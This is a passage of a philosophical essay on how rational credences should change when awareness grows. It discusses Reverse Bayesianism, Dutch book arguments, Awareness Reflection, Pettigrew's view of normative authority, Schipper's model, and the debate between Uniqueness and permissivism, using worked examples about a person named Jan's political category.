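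*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes that the bookmaker should have a spreadsheet listing your propositions and your credence in each, and no other information about the world. You are incoherent if he can use the spreadsheet alone to design bets that you will accept and that he knows will lose you money. In Jan's case, your spreadsheet has no row for "ordoliberal", so he can't tell from it that he should buy a ticket on "liberal" from you. He should sell you one if he expects you to think of kinds of conservative instead. By this standard, your response to ordoliberals doesn't make you incoherent. But the standard may be too lenient, since your spreadsheet needn't contain your plan for responding to evidence either.

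Someone could reply that the bookmaker doesn't have to predict anything. If he knows how you tend to respond to new categories, he can buy the ticket and then tell you about ordoliberals himself, without any inside information about Jan. I think this makes the loss more troubling, but it doesn't show which of your credences was wrong. When he makes his first bet, the bookmaker knows of a distinction that would affect how you spread your credence, and you don't. People often lose money to someone who has thought about a question for longer. If he had sold you the ticket for £2 and bought it back for £3, you would have made a sure gain from the same two sets of credences.

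Philosophers also disagree more generally about bets made at different times. Bas van Fraassen argued that you face a sure loss unless you satisfy his Reflection principle, on which your credence in X, conditional on later having credence r in X, should be r. In David Christensen's counterexample, you have taken a drug that will make you very confident that you can fly. Reflection requires you to be confident already, which is absurd. Briggs responds by separating the betting arguments that reveal incoherence from those that don't, whether or not the bets are simultaneous. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* criticizes Briggs's test on the ground that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, denies that people who violate Reflection face a sure loss at all, once a sure loss is properly defined.

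Weak Reflection avoids Christensen's counterexample because it applies to your present and future credences together, so we can blame the future ones. We can't do this in the ordoliberal case, because 1/3 in each of the three categories and 1/4 in each of the four both seem reasonable on their own. Any irrationality must therefore lie in the move between them. Pettigrew faces the same difficulty with a permissivist whose only possible future credences differ from her present ones although she learns nothing in between, and he has no firm view.

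### Expansion and Shimony's argument

Expansion causes a worse problem for Weak Reflection. Before you thought of leftists, you were certain that Jan was a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, so your three credences added up to 1. Suppose your plan has several possible results, and result i gives a credence of mᵢ to some new hypothesis outside the old three. In that result, your credences in the old three add up to 1 − mᵢ. The weighted average of these totals has to be 1, so

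λ₁m₁ + … + λₙmₙ = 0.

None of these terms can be negative, so mᵢ must be 0 in every result with a positive weight. Under the weaker principle, you can avoid this by giving a result zero weight, but under the stronger one you can't. The stronger principle therefore requires you to give every such hypothesis a credence of 0, which is the same mistake the food inspector made.

Suppose you pay £4 for a ticket that pays £4 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You think these are the only possibilities, so you are certain you will get your money back. Then you realise Jan could be a leftist, and you give that a credence of 1/4. The ticket is now worth £3 to you, so you sell it for £3. You have lost £1 whatever Jan's politics are.

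Yet selling the ticket was sensible, because you had just noticed a way it could be worthless. If you made a mistake, it was being certain that the three categories covered everything, and giving "leftist" a credence of 0 would repeat that mistake.

An argument that Pettigrew traces to Abner Shimony's 1955 work supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose you have credence 1/3 in each of the three categories. You are then willing to pay £1 for each of three tickets, one paying £3 if Jan is a liberal, another if she is a centrist, and the third if she is a conservative. You get your £3 back if she belongs to any of these categories, but you lose it if she is a leftist. You can lose but can't gain, and the same is true whenever you divide all your credence among possibilities that don't exhaust the options.

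Pettigrew regards a possible loss with no possible gain as slightly weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss. But this argument doesn't need bets at different times or a bookmaker who can see what you can't. Once you have the concept of a leftist, you can see the problem with the three tickets, and it gives you a reason to change your credences.

Shimony's argument doesn't determine how much you should change your old credences. Suppose you give "leftist" 1/13 and divide the rest equally. Each ticket is now worth 12/13 of a pound to you, so you would pay about £2.77 for all three. You would gain 23p if Jan belongs to an old category and lose £2.77 if she is a leftist, so a gain is possible again. Any credence above 0 in "leftist" has this effect, and you could also change the ratios between the old three without becoming vulnerable. The argument therefore rules out Conservatism in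 an expansion, but it doesn't establish Reverse Bayesianism.

If you accept both betting arguments, no response to "leftist" is safe, because a credence of 0 exposes you to Shimony's bets and anything higher exposes you to a loss on the £4 ticket. I would trust Shimony's argument, because it shows a fault in credences you could still hold now, whereas you lose money on the £4 ticket for correcting them.

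### Anticipating that you have missed something

You could have avoided the £4 loss by suspecting from the start that your list was incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, consider people who anticipate awareness growth in this way. They doubt that a catch-all can stand for everything a person has left out, but they allow her one that stands for whatever she suspects she is missing.

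In Steele and Stefánsson's example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach or stay at home, and the only kinds of weather you can think of are sunny and cloudy. You suspect that you have forgotten one, which is in fact mist. Your credences are 0.4 in sunny, 0.4 in cloudy and 0.2 in the catch-all. If you expect to be less confident of sun once you remember what you have forgotten, it seems that you should lower your credence in sun already. They ask why you wouldn't trust someone who is exactly like you except that she is aware of more.

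They call the resulting norm Awareness Reflection. If you predict that nothing will happen to you between now and some later time except that your awareness grows, your present credence in each proposition should equal the credence you expect to have in it then. To find the expected credence, you weight each possible future credence by how likely you think you are to end up with it. They also state the norm in a conditional form:

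c(X | my credences will be c′) = c′(X).

The condition that nothing else happens matters because you have no reason to defer to your later self if you expect a drug or an overwhelming experience to change how you think.

The betting argument resembles van Fraassen's. Suppose your credence in sun is 0.4. You think there is an even chance that remembering the missing weather will lower it to 0.2, and an even chance that it will stay at 0.4. But you don't regard the fall as a sign of anything, so your credence in sun is 0.4 even on the supposition that it will fall. Your expected future credence is 0.3, which violates the norm. Using the recipe that Steele and Stefánsson give, with figures of my own, a bookmaker first sells you three bets at prices you consider fair:

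| Bet | Price | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | £100 if your credence falls and it is sunny |
| 2 | £20 | £40 if your credence doesn't fall |
| 3 | £10 | £20 if your credence falls |

You have paid £50. If your credence doesn't fall, you receive £40 from the second bet and have lost £10. If it does fall, you receive £20 from the third bet. The bookmaker then pays you £20, a fair price by your new credence of 0.2, for a ticket that pays him £100 if it is sunny. If it is sunny, the £100 you owe him cancels the £100 you win on the first bet, and otherwise neither of you owes anything, so you have again lost £10.

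This bookmaker uses your opinions about your own future credences, so he doesn't need to know about mist, and you can see the loss coming as clearly as he can. The objection about foresight therefore fails if you have those opinions. Steele and Stefánsson wonder how often anyone would. You would need a credence in each set of credences you might come to hold, and certainty that nothing else will affect your thinking. If you have no view about what your future credences will be, there is no expected credence for your present one to match, and the bookmaker has no basis for his bets. They reply that you can predict how a new idea will affect your old opinions without predicting the idea itself.

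Awareness Reflection is also more demanding than Weak Reflection because it uses your own credences as the weights. In the left-right case, any weights that produced 1/2 satisfied Weak Reflection. But if you thought you were three times as likely to fall to 5/12 in "left" as to rise to 7/12, your expected credence would be 11/24, and Awareness Reflection would no longer let you keep 1/2.

### How Awareness Reflection differs from fixed ratios

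You can satisfy Awareness Reflection while being certain that your ratios will change. Suppose you think you will end up in one of two states, each equally likely:

| | Sunny | Clouded | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After remembering, first possibility | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After remembering, second possibility | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Your expected credences in sunny and clouded are both 0.4, so you satisfy the norm. But you now think the two are equally likely, and you know you will soon think one is three times as likely as the other. If Reverse Bayesianism is a norm for plans, you are already violating it.

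If you plan to follow Reverse Bayesianism, your expected credences will equal your present ones. Since you have a catch-all, any growth you anticipate is formally a refinement, so planning to preserve the ratios between your old credences means planning to keep every one of them. Steele and Stefánsson object to Reverse Bayesianism as a general norm because their betting argument supports only the weaker requirement that your expected credences equal your present ones.

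The difference can affect what you do today. If you care only about your expected future credences, you will act like someone who expects no change. If you dislike uncertainty about your own future beliefs, you might stay home, because you don't want to arrive at the beach and find that you now think clouds are three times as likely as sun.

Steele and Stefánsson extend the norm to preferences. If you prefer the beach but predict that you will prefer to stay at home once you remember the missing kind of weather, you should be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying at home. But it seems irrational to pay to stop yourself from acting on greater awareness. They contrast this with a parent who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, so that he won't be tempted to have another child later. He is protecting a decision made with more vivid knowledge of what having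 a child involves.

Awareness Reflection constrains your predictions about your credences, but not the credences you actually adopt. If you predict that your credence in sun will be either 0.6 or 0.2, and then you remember mist and end up at 0.9, your prediction was wrong but you haven't violated the norm.

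## When old credences lose their authority

Gallow's argument supports Conservatism when awareness grows by refinement, but it depends on using your old credences to judge the expected accuracy of new ones. Pettigrew asks why you should still use them this way after a discovery. He argues that you ought to use your old credences, in decisions and in judging other credences, only while they have "normative authority" for you. He thinks awareness growth often ends that authority, and that no norm determines when it should.

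### Where the authority comes from

Pettigrew first considers an objection to Gallow's argument that, if it worked, would stop the argument from supporting even conditionalization. Suppose you have a credence of 7/12 that Jan is a conservative, then learn that Jan isn't. Your old credences were flawed, so it seems odd to consult them about what to believe next. By this reasoning, old credences would lose their authority whenever you got new evidence.

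He replies that you always knew your old credences were flawed in this sense, because none of them was 0 or 1. The objector can answer that you now know where the flaw is and how to fix it, by giving credence 1 to what you have learned. But that step needs justifying, and Gallow's argument justifies it by using the old credences to evaluate the possible new ones. The objector therefore relies on a norm whose best defence assumes that the old credences have authority, which she denies.

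So evidence doesn't automatically remove the authority of old credences, but something else might. To find out what, Pettigrew asks why they have any authority. If permissivism is true, your old credences were one of several rational responses to your evidence. Their authority can't come from being more rational than the others, and they might even be worse than many of them. On Elizabeth Jackson's version of permissivism, every response above a certain standard is rational, even if one response is best.

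The only thing that distinguishes your credences, then, is that you hold them. Pettigrew says you "inhabit" them. They record what you think the world is like, and as long as they do, rationality requires you to act on them. But it doesn't require you to keep inhabiting them. Illness, bereavement or political upheaval can lead people to look at their own beliefs from outside. Noticing that your starting credences were somewhat arbitrary, or becoming convinced of permissivism, can do the same. You then stop seeing the world through the beliefs you are examining, but you don't reach a neutral standpoint, since permissivists tend to deny that there is one. You may then choose other credences, as long as they are also rational.

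This argument relies on permissivism in two places. If only one set of credences were rational, you would have a better reason to hold it than the fact that it was yours, and if you set it aside, you would have no other rational set to adopt.

A norm that binds you only while you accept your old credences still constrains you, because it excludes some changes. Suppose you learn that Jan isn't a conservative, and you still think that a liberal is more likely than a centrist by 3 to 2, but you slip and end up with credence 1/5 in liberal and 4/5 in centrist. You have made a mistake by the standards of a view you still hold. But you wouldn't violate the norm by giving up that view.

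### Why new concepts do this more often than evidence

The possibilities you know of influence how you set your credences. When you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, you may conclude that your earlier picture was incomplete, and this can lead you to stop judging by the credences you based on it. Keeping 1/3 in "liberal" still has the best expected accuracy according to your old credences of 1/3 in each of three categories. But if you no longer see the world that way, this gives you no reason to keep it, and you may move to 1/4 in each of the four categories.

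Pettigrew compares this to hearing a sceptical hypothesis for the first time. Bertrand Russell suggested that the world might have come into existence five minutes ago, with all our apparent memories of a longer past. Someone new to this idea may stop trusting the beliefs she would normally use to assess it. The philosopher Stanley Cavell wrote of the vertigo and terror that such hypotheses cause. Pettigrew thinks part of what Cavell meant is that our old beliefs lose their authority all at once.

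You can also step outside your credences because you discover a rational flaw in them. For example, once you think of leftists, Shimony's betting argument reveals such a flaw in your old credences about Jan. Pettigrew thinks that in such cases rationality can require you to change your credences, not just permit it.

New evidence can also make your old credences lose their authority. If it does, Pettigrew says, you may drop them, choose another prior, and condition it on all your evidence. So conditionalization, too, applies only if your old credences keep their authority when the evidence comes in. But he thinks evidence rarely takes that authority away, because you have usually already considered that you might get the evidence, whereas you can't consider a particular concept before you have it.

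This shows at most a difference of degree. People often learn things they had never considered learning, and a biologist may find a new species without being surprised that there was one to find. If surprise is what makes people give up their credences, very surprising evidence should do so too, and some new concepts shouldn't.

### Which credences lose it

Pettigrew treats the question of when credences lose their authority as descriptive. On his view, there are norms for what to believe if your old credences keep their authority, but none for whether they should keep it. He says they tend to lose it when you realise that, if you had known of the new possibility from the start, you would have had different ur-priors (the credences a person has, or would have had, before getting any evidence), and that conditioning those on your evidence so far would not have led to your current credences.

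Here is an example of my own. You start with credence 1/3 that Jan is a liberal, 1/3 that she is a centrist and 1/3 that she is a conservative. Then you learn that she signed a petition that a liberal is twice as likely to sign as a centrist or a conservative, and you conditionalize. Later, you discover that there are two kinds of liberal, and you think each kind is as likely to sign as you had thought liberals were.

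| | Ordoliberal | Classical liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your actual credences | 1/2 (both kinds together) | | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The ur-prior you would have had | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| That ur-prior after the petition | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If you had known of all four categories, you would now have a credence of 2/3 rather than 1/2 that Jan is a liberal. Once you notice this, you may well give up your current credences and adopt the ones in the last row. You keep your evidence, because you condition the new ur-prior on it.

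Pettigrew's description also distinguishes Mahtani's shower case from her coin case. If you had known of the other tenant from the start, you would have divided your credence among three people instead of two. If you had known about the Stonehenge design, you would still have given heads 1/2, but you would have given the lion less. So your old credence in the lion loses its authority, while your old credence in heads keeps it.

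Usually only some of your old credences lose their authority. When you first think of leftists, you already have credences about what you had for breakfast, your friends' birthdays, and how many white rhinos are left in the wild. You would have had the same credences about these things if you had always known about leftists, so they keep their authority. Gallow's argument then applies to them, and you should leave them as they are because you have learned no evidence. Only your credences about Jan's politics, and perhaps other people's, are open to revision. Pettigrew thinks nearly all cases are like this. A sceptical hypothesis is unusual because it can unsettle all your credences at once.

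The same idea applies to your credences about Jan's politics, which were 3/12 in "liberal", 2/12 in "centrist" and 7/12 in "conservative". Suppose you decide that if you had known of leftists, you would now have credence 1/13 in "leftist", 3/13 in "liberal", 2/13 in "centrist" and 7/13 in "conservative". Each of your old credences would have been different, but your comparative opinions about the old categories would have been the same. If those comparative opinions keep their authority, the version of Gallow's argument that assesses only conditional credences requires you to preserve the ratios between your old credences. On this reading, Reverse Bayesianism is right for people whose comparative opinions keep their authority after the discovery, and the counterexamples to it involve people whose comparative opinions lose it.

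Your response can be rational without fitting Pettigrew's description. He doesn't count you as irrational if you realise that you would have started with different ur-priors but keep your current credences, or if you realise that you would have started with the same ur-priors but abandon your current credences. Someone might acquire the concept of a leftist, give no credence to Jan's being one, and become much more confident that Jan is a liberal. Pettigrew can't object to this, provided that she really has stepped outside her old credences and that her new ones would have been a rational place to start. His view doesn't require a reason to change the ratio, although the person has one in all the counterexamples to the ratio rule.

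### Changing your mind for no reason

You can use this freedom even without gaining a new concept. Suppose that 0.4 and 0.8 are both rational credences in rain tomorrow, given your evidence. This morning your credence was 0.4. By the afternoon, you have learned nothing and thought of nothing new, but you have set aside that credence and adopted 0.8 instead. On Pettigrew's account, this switch, which philosophers call flip-flopping, isn't irrational. Many would take that as a reason to reject the account.

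Roger White used a similar case in 2005 to argue against permissivism. He reasoned that if two opinions would both be rational, it can't matter how you come to hold one of them, so you could choose the one you like better or flip a coin, which seems absurd. *Impermissive Bayesianism* gives permissivists two replies. First, it can be permissible to have a credence of 0.8 but not to switch to it, because conditionalization forbids you to change your credence without evidence. Second, permissivists can add rules about how to form beliefs, such as a rule against coin flips, because whether the process matters is a separate question from whether the evidence permits only one opinion.

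Pettigrew can't use conditionalization to forbid the switch, because he thinks it applies only while your old credence has authority, and the flip-flopper's has lost it. He could add rules about how to form beliefs, but they would have to let people set aside their credences after a discovery and not on a whim, and he says no such norms exist.

The measure of accuracy seems to make his position worse. As in the ordoliberal case, some credence in between would have been more accurate in total if you had held it both times. Here is an example with the Brier score, counting only your credence in rain (the numbers are mine):

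| Credence in the morning, then in the afternoon | Total penalty if it rains | Total penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 both times | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 both times | 0.72 | 0.32 |

You would have done better with 0.6 both times, whatever the weather. Pettigrew agrees that if you could choose all your credences in advance, it would be irrational to choose 0.4 followed by 0.8. But in the afternoon, you can't choose 0.6 for both times, because you already had a credence of 0.4 in the morning. You can keep 0.4 or change to 0.8. Keeping 0.4 will turn out better if it doesn't rain, and changing will turn out better if it does, so the table gives you no reason to keep 0.4.

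I think this reply succeeds against the accuracy objection, but it leaves a problem about plans. Pettigrew concedes that you shouldn't choose in advance to change from 0.4 to 0.8, so you shouldn't plan to flip-flop. Suppose that in the morning you plan to keep 0.4 unless you learn something, and in the afternoon you change to 0.8 anyway. Then either stepping outside a belief is a reason to abandon the plan, or you violate Diachronic Continence, the norm of following through on your plans. Pettigrew could reject that norm, but the planning arguments for conditionalization depend on it.

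Flip-flopping may also be bad for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Titelbaum (2015), in *Continuing on*, argues that changing your beliefs while your evidence stays the same undermines your reasoning, because reasoning takes time. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.4, and you conclude from this that you should hold a party outdoors. While you are working out where to put the tables, your credence changes to 0.8 without your noticing. You end up with a plan based on an opinion you no longer hold. Titelbaum adds that even an ideal reasoner would face this problem if she had a physical brain, since a brain takes time to move from one belief to another. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, similarly argues that there must be norms for how attitudes change over time, because there are norms for reasoning.

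This objection applies best to changes you don't notice. Titelbaum himself distinguishes them from deliberate changes of mind, which he thinks are no more dangerous than other kinds of reasoning. A person who reconsiders her credences because she has discovered a new political category knows that she is doing so. If she had concluded from Jan's probable conservatism that Jan would dislike a certain speaker, she can reconsider that too. So we can accept Titelbaum's explanation of what is wrong with unnoticed flip-flops and still accept most of what Pettigrew says about awareness growth. However, the flip-flopper who deliberately moves from 0.4 to 0.8 also escapes the objection, as long as she keeps track of what she had concluded from 0.4.

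Woodard, in *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, tries to explain why it seems worse to change your mind often than to do it once. Two history buffs, Tom and Fran, have the same evidence about how Amelia Earhart died. Tom believes for half of June that she died in a plane crash, then reassesses the evidence and decides that she died in Japanese captivity. Fran switches between the two theories every day. Tom seems reasonable, and even admirably open-minded, but Fran doesn't. According to Woodard, as Fran keeps changing her mind, she gets evidence that she won't settle on an answer, which is in turn evidence that she is bad at judging the question. She then has a reason to distrust whichever theory she currently believes.

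This account limits flip-flopping without requiring anyone to stand by her old credences, and it treats awareness growth differently from mere vacillation. Woodard allows frequent changes of mind if the person has good reason to think that she is improving, as when the evidence is complicated and she notices something new each time. Someone who revises her opinion of Jan each time she learns a new political category is in that position. But Woodard's explanation doesn't count against a single flip-flop if the person has redeliberated. If she has instead jumped from one opinion to another as if by a coin flip, Woodard thinks that even one change is bad. Pettigrew's flip-flopper is hard to classify because she has reconsidered her credence in rain, but both credences are rational on her evidence, so reconsidering didn't have to give her a reason to prefer 0.8.

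You could also prevent flip-flopping by tying your credences to a fixed ur-prior instead of to your previous credences. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, reports that several authors have proposed replacing conditionalization with a rule based on ur-priors, partly because conditionalization can't handle learning about new theories. If your credences must always be your ur-prior conditioned on your total evidence, you can't move from 0.4 to 0.8 without new evidence unless you change your ur-prior. But if you may never change your ur-prior, it has to cover hypotheses you haven't thought of. If you may change it when your awareness grows, we still need to know whether you may also change it at other times for no reason.

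### A rule for dismissing a prior

Pettigrew leaves it to psychology to determine when old credences lose their authority. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper 2025) proposes a model in which a rule settles this. Schipper shares Pettigrew's worry that you formed your old credences, and so the ratios between them, from a list of possibilities that turned out to be incomplete, which makes it unclear why you should keep them. He assumes that you were never completely confident in those credences, rather than saying that you may set them aside.

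In Schipper's model, you have a second-order belief that spreads your confidence over several possible priors, and you use the prior you are most confident in. When your awareness grows, you extend each prior to the new possibilities in the ways that preserve its old ratios. You then divide all your confidence in each prior among its extensions and use the extension you are most confident in.

The winner can be an extension of a prior that you weren't using before. Schipper gives an abstract example, which we can apply to Jan. You have 9/10 confidence in a prior that gives 1/2 each to "left" and "right", and 1/10 confidence in one that gives 2/3 to "left" and 1/3 to "right". So you use the even prior. Then you learn to distinguish libertarians from authoritarians. You have no idea how common libertarians are, so you extend the even prior in ten ways. On these, the probability that Jan is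 a libertarian is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 9/10, whether she is on the left or the right. You extend the other prior in only one way, giving 3/6 to left-libertarian and 1/6 to each of the other three possibilities. (The extension of this prior that Schipper's example uses doesn't preserve its ratio of 2 to 1, so I have taken one from elsewhere in his note that does.)

| Prior | Confidence before | Number of extensions | Confidence in each extension |
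|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 left, 1/2 right | 9/10 | 10 | 9/100 |
| 2/3 left, 1/3 right | 1/10 | 1 | 1/10 |

You now have the most confidence in the extension based on the second prior, so your credence in "left" rises from 1/2 to 2/3. To an outsider, you seem to have broken Reverse Bayesianism, although you followed it for each prior and for your confidence in the priors. Schipper shows that this can happen however little you doubted the even prior. If your doubt was only one in a hundred, you would need a hundred extensions.

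Schipper's model can also cover evidence if we combine it with the 2012 model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva that inspired it. In Ortoleva's model, you conditionalize as long as your prior gave the evidence at least a certain minimum probability. Otherwise you drop the prior, update your confidence in all the priors, and switch to the one you are now most confident in. For example, suppose the minimum is 5%, and you have 9/10 confidence in a prior that gives a 1% chance that Jan will appear at a certain rally and 1/10 in one that gives a 50% chance. If she appears, your confidence in the second prior rises to about 85% (my calculation), so you switch to it. Learning that she isn't a conservative, which you thought had a 5/12 chance, would leave your prior in place. For awareness growth, Schipper drops the minimum and has you reconsider your prior every time, because you never gave any probability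 to a possibility you hadn't conceived of. The combined model therefore fits Pettigrew's view that evidence unsettles people less often than new concepts do, but in the model the probability of the evidence determines when it does.

Schipper's rule forbids some of what Pettigrew permits. If you have complete confidence in a single prior, you can never dismiss it, and the rule reduces to ordinary Reverse Bayesianism. If you have some doubt, you can switch only to an extension of a prior you already had some confidence in. So in the ordoliberal case, you could move from 1/3 to 1/2 in "liberal" only if you had taken that possibility seriously before you knew that there were two kinds of liberal. Someone who divides her credence evenly whenever she finds a new category probably hadn't. The rule also forbids flip-flopping about rain, because it lets you choose again only when you get evidence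 or a new concept.

But the rule can change your credence without a good reason. In the example, distinguishing libertarians from authoritarians gave you no reason to think that Jan was on the left. You still had 9/10 confidence in the even prior. If you had averaged the priors, weighted by your confidence in each, your credence in "left" would have been about 0.52 both before and after. You moved to 2/3 only because you could think of many ways to extend one prior and one way to extend the other, and because the model requires you to choose a single distribution instead of averaging. Schipper acknowledges that this choice gives the model a non-Bayesian flavour.

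The rule also doesn't settle whether you will dismiss your prior. Reverse Bayesianism fixes your total confidence in the extensions of the even prior at 9/10, but you may divide it among them however you like. If you put all of it on one extension, you keep your credence of 1/2 in "left", and if you spread it evenly over ten extensions, you move to 2/3.

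## Norms that could replace the conservative rules

On Pettigrew's view, someone who sets her old credences aside after hearing the word "leftist" may, for no reason, become much more confident that Jan is a liberal. If that seems too lenient, and fixed ratios seem too strict, we might look for a norm that limits her new credences without tying them to her old ones. Awareness Reflection constrains only her predictions about her credences, and Schipper's second-order rule still preserves the ratios within each prior, so neither is such a norm.

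### What the evidence supports

Uniqueness would settle the matter if we could say which credences the evidence supports. The best-known proposal is to maximize entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy measures how evenly you spread your credence. With base-2 logarithms, credences of 1/4 in each of the four political categories have an entropy of 2. Giving "leftist" 1/4 and scaling the other three to 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16 gives an entropy of about 1.85. With no evidence about Jan, you should therefore choose the even division.

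Any evidence you have rules out some credences before you compare the entropy of the rest. In Mahtani's coin case, you know that the coin is fair, so you consider only credences that give heads 1/2. The most even of these give 1/4 to the lion and 1/4 to Stonehenge. In her shower case, you have no reason to favour any of the three people, so each gets 1/3. You therefore keep heads at 1/2 in the coin case and lower your credence in the landlord in the shower case, as Mahtani's cases seem to require, without using your old credences.

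The trouble, as in the ordoliberal case, is that the answer depends on how you divide the possibilities. Here is your credence that Jan is a liberal, on no evidence, under four divisions:

| Your list of possibilities | Credence in "liberal" |
|---|---|
| Liberal, not a liberal | 1/2 |
| Liberal, centrist, conservative | 1/3 |
| Liberal, centrist, conservative, leftist | 1/4 |
| Ordoliberal, classical liberal, centrist, conservative, leftist | 2/5 |

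Two people with the same evidence about Jan but different political vocabularies will have different credences, which Uniqueness was supposed to rule out. A defender of Uniqueness could say that rational credences depend on both your evidence and your agenda, but then just learning a distinction could change what it is rational for you to believe about Jan. She could instead say that one of the divisions is right, but she would have to say which.

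Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, notes that this is especially hard when there is a continuum of possibilities. In van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and you have to decide how confident to be that the next cube will have sides of half a foot or less. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over the possible face areas, the answer is 1/4, because a cube with half-foot sides has faces of a quarter of a square foot. If you spread it evenly over the possible volumes, the answer is 1/8.

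According to Schoenfield, defenders of Uniqueness generally don't base their view on a formula like maximum entropy. They accept that nobody may be able to explain why a credence should be 0.232 instead of 0.233, but defend Uniqueness because they think permissivism has worse problems. This makes the view harder to refute, but less useful to someone who has just thought of leftists, because she knows that only one credence is right and has no way to find out which.

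### Why rational credences should be accurate

Sophie Horowitz and others have challenged permissivists to explain why someone who wants accurate credences should want rational ones. Suppose every credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.8 is rational, and yours is 0.4. Moving to 0.8 would raise your expected Brier penalty by 0.16, while moving to 0.39 would raise it by only 0.0001. So you expect the irrational 0.39 to be more accurate than the rational 0.8, and it isn't clear why you should care about staying inside the rational range.

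Schoenfield argues that Uniqueness doesn't provide the easy explanation it seems to. If only one credence is rational, whoever has it expects it to be more accurate than any other, because the measure is strictly proper. But it doesn't follow that they expect the rational credence, whatever it is, to be the most accurate, unless they are certain which credence is rational. Suppose the rational credence is 0.6, and you have it. Perhaps a reliable source has told you that you always come within 0.1 of the rational credence but hit it only a third of the time. You should then suspect that the rational credence is something like 0.55 or 0.65, and you expect those to be less accurate than 0.6.

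This argument assumes that a rational person can be unsure which credences are rational. It also assumes that what is rational for you depends only on your mental states, described without reference to whether your beliefs are true. Otherwise, a defender could say that the rational credences are the accurate ones.

Schoenfield's own account starts from the ways of forming beliefs that you think lead to accuracy. If you were programming a robot to have beliefs that are as accurate as possible, you would have to describe its methods without using words like "rational". You also couldn't tell it to believe only truths, because its beliefs must depend on the information it gets. You might have it give heads a credence of 0.5 when it believes that a coin is fair, but you probably wouldn't care whether it gave 0.632 or 0.633 to rain in Honolulu next New Year's Day. If "rational" means consistent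 with the methods you would choose, it is clear why you would want to be rational, and many credences will often qualify. If rationality instead requires one exact number, a defender of Uniqueness has to explain why meeting that requirement would make you more accurate.

If Schoenfield is right, permissivists have the better answer to a challenge that was supposed to defeat them, though she doesn't claim to have refuted Uniqueness. Her argument suits awareness growth because it is most convincing for propositions in which you don't yet have a credence. Once your credence is 0.6, you expect 0.6 to do best, so it is harder to say that you regard other credences as equally good. When you first think of leftists, you have no credence in "Jan is a leftist", and the argument supports letting you choose from many values. It gives less support to changing your credences in "liberal" and "centrist",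 which you already have. Schoenfield would still call other credences rational if your methods permit them when you set aside your current credence. This resembles Pettigrew's idea of stepping outside your credences.

### Attitudes to epistemic risk

Pettigrew has another defence of permissivism, inspired by William James's point that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims, which people can weigh differently. He treats choosing an ur-prior as a decision in which you care only about accuracy. You have no credences yet, so you can't calculate expected accuracy. Instead, you weight each option's accuracy in its best case, its worst case and the cases in between according to your attitude to risk.

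Here are the Brier penalties for two ways of spreading your credence over Jan's three original categories:

| Credences | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1/2, 3/10, 1/5 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

If you care only about the worst case, you should choose credences of 1/3 each, because every other option has a higher penalty in its worst case. Suppose instead that you give a weight of 1/2 to the best case, 3/10 to the middle case and 1/5 to the worst. Credences of 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5 then have a weighted penalty of 0.62, and no other option does better. The weighted penalty is the same whichever category gets which credence, so you could rationally adopt any of six sets of credences.

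A person who cares only about the worst case therefore has the maximum entropy credences, which are 1/3 in each category at first and 1/4 in each once she thinks of leftists. A bolder person has much more freedom, because her weights for three cases don't determine her weights for four, and she can again assign the resulting credences to the categories in any order. She might go from thinking that Jan is probably a conservative to thinking that Jan is probably a liberal.

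Under the Brier score, every coherent set of credences is optimal for some attitude to risk. You can find such an attitude by using the credences as the weights, with the largest on the best case and the smallest on the worst. So this approach limits your credences only if we fix your attitude to risk or find a reason to call some attitudes irrational.

### Keeping credence in reserve

We could ask what you should have believed before a discovery, rather than what your evidence supports after it. If you had kept some credence for "none of these" instead of giving it all to three political categories, you could have moved some of that credence to leftists after the discovery. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires such a catch-all.

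De Canson derives the requirement from two features of orthodox Bayesianism. The whole space of possibilities represents a necessary proposition, and a coherent person who has a credence in a proposition also has one in its negation. "Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative" is not a necessary proposition, so if you have a credence in it, you also have one in "Jan is none of these", even if you don't expect a discovery. That proposition is as ordinary as the proposition that it won't rain, which anyone who wonders whether it will rain also has a credence in.

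On this view, all awareness growth is refinement. When you think of leftists, you learn to tell apart "leftist" and "something else still", two possibilities that you had lumped together in a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson agree that this treatment would be "far more elegant" than their own approach. But they object that you can't specify what a catch-all contains, and they allow one only for people who suspect that they have missed something.

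De Canson replies that you can know a lot about a catch-all without knowing what falls under it. In her example, you are about to unwrap a book, and novels and poetry collections are the only kinds you can think of. If the friend who gave it to you loves experimental literature, you may have good reason to think it is neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that nobody has formulated the true theory. De Canson adds that ordinary propositions can be just as hard to understand as catch-alls. If a physicist tells you that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, you may understand neither any better than "some other theory".

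I think this shows that a credence in a catch-all can be reasonable, but not that everyone must have one. The stronger claim depends on taking the space of possibilities to represent a necessary proposition. Steele and Stefánsson take the space to contain only the possibilities that the person is aware of, so someone who is aware of three has no further possibility to assign credence to.

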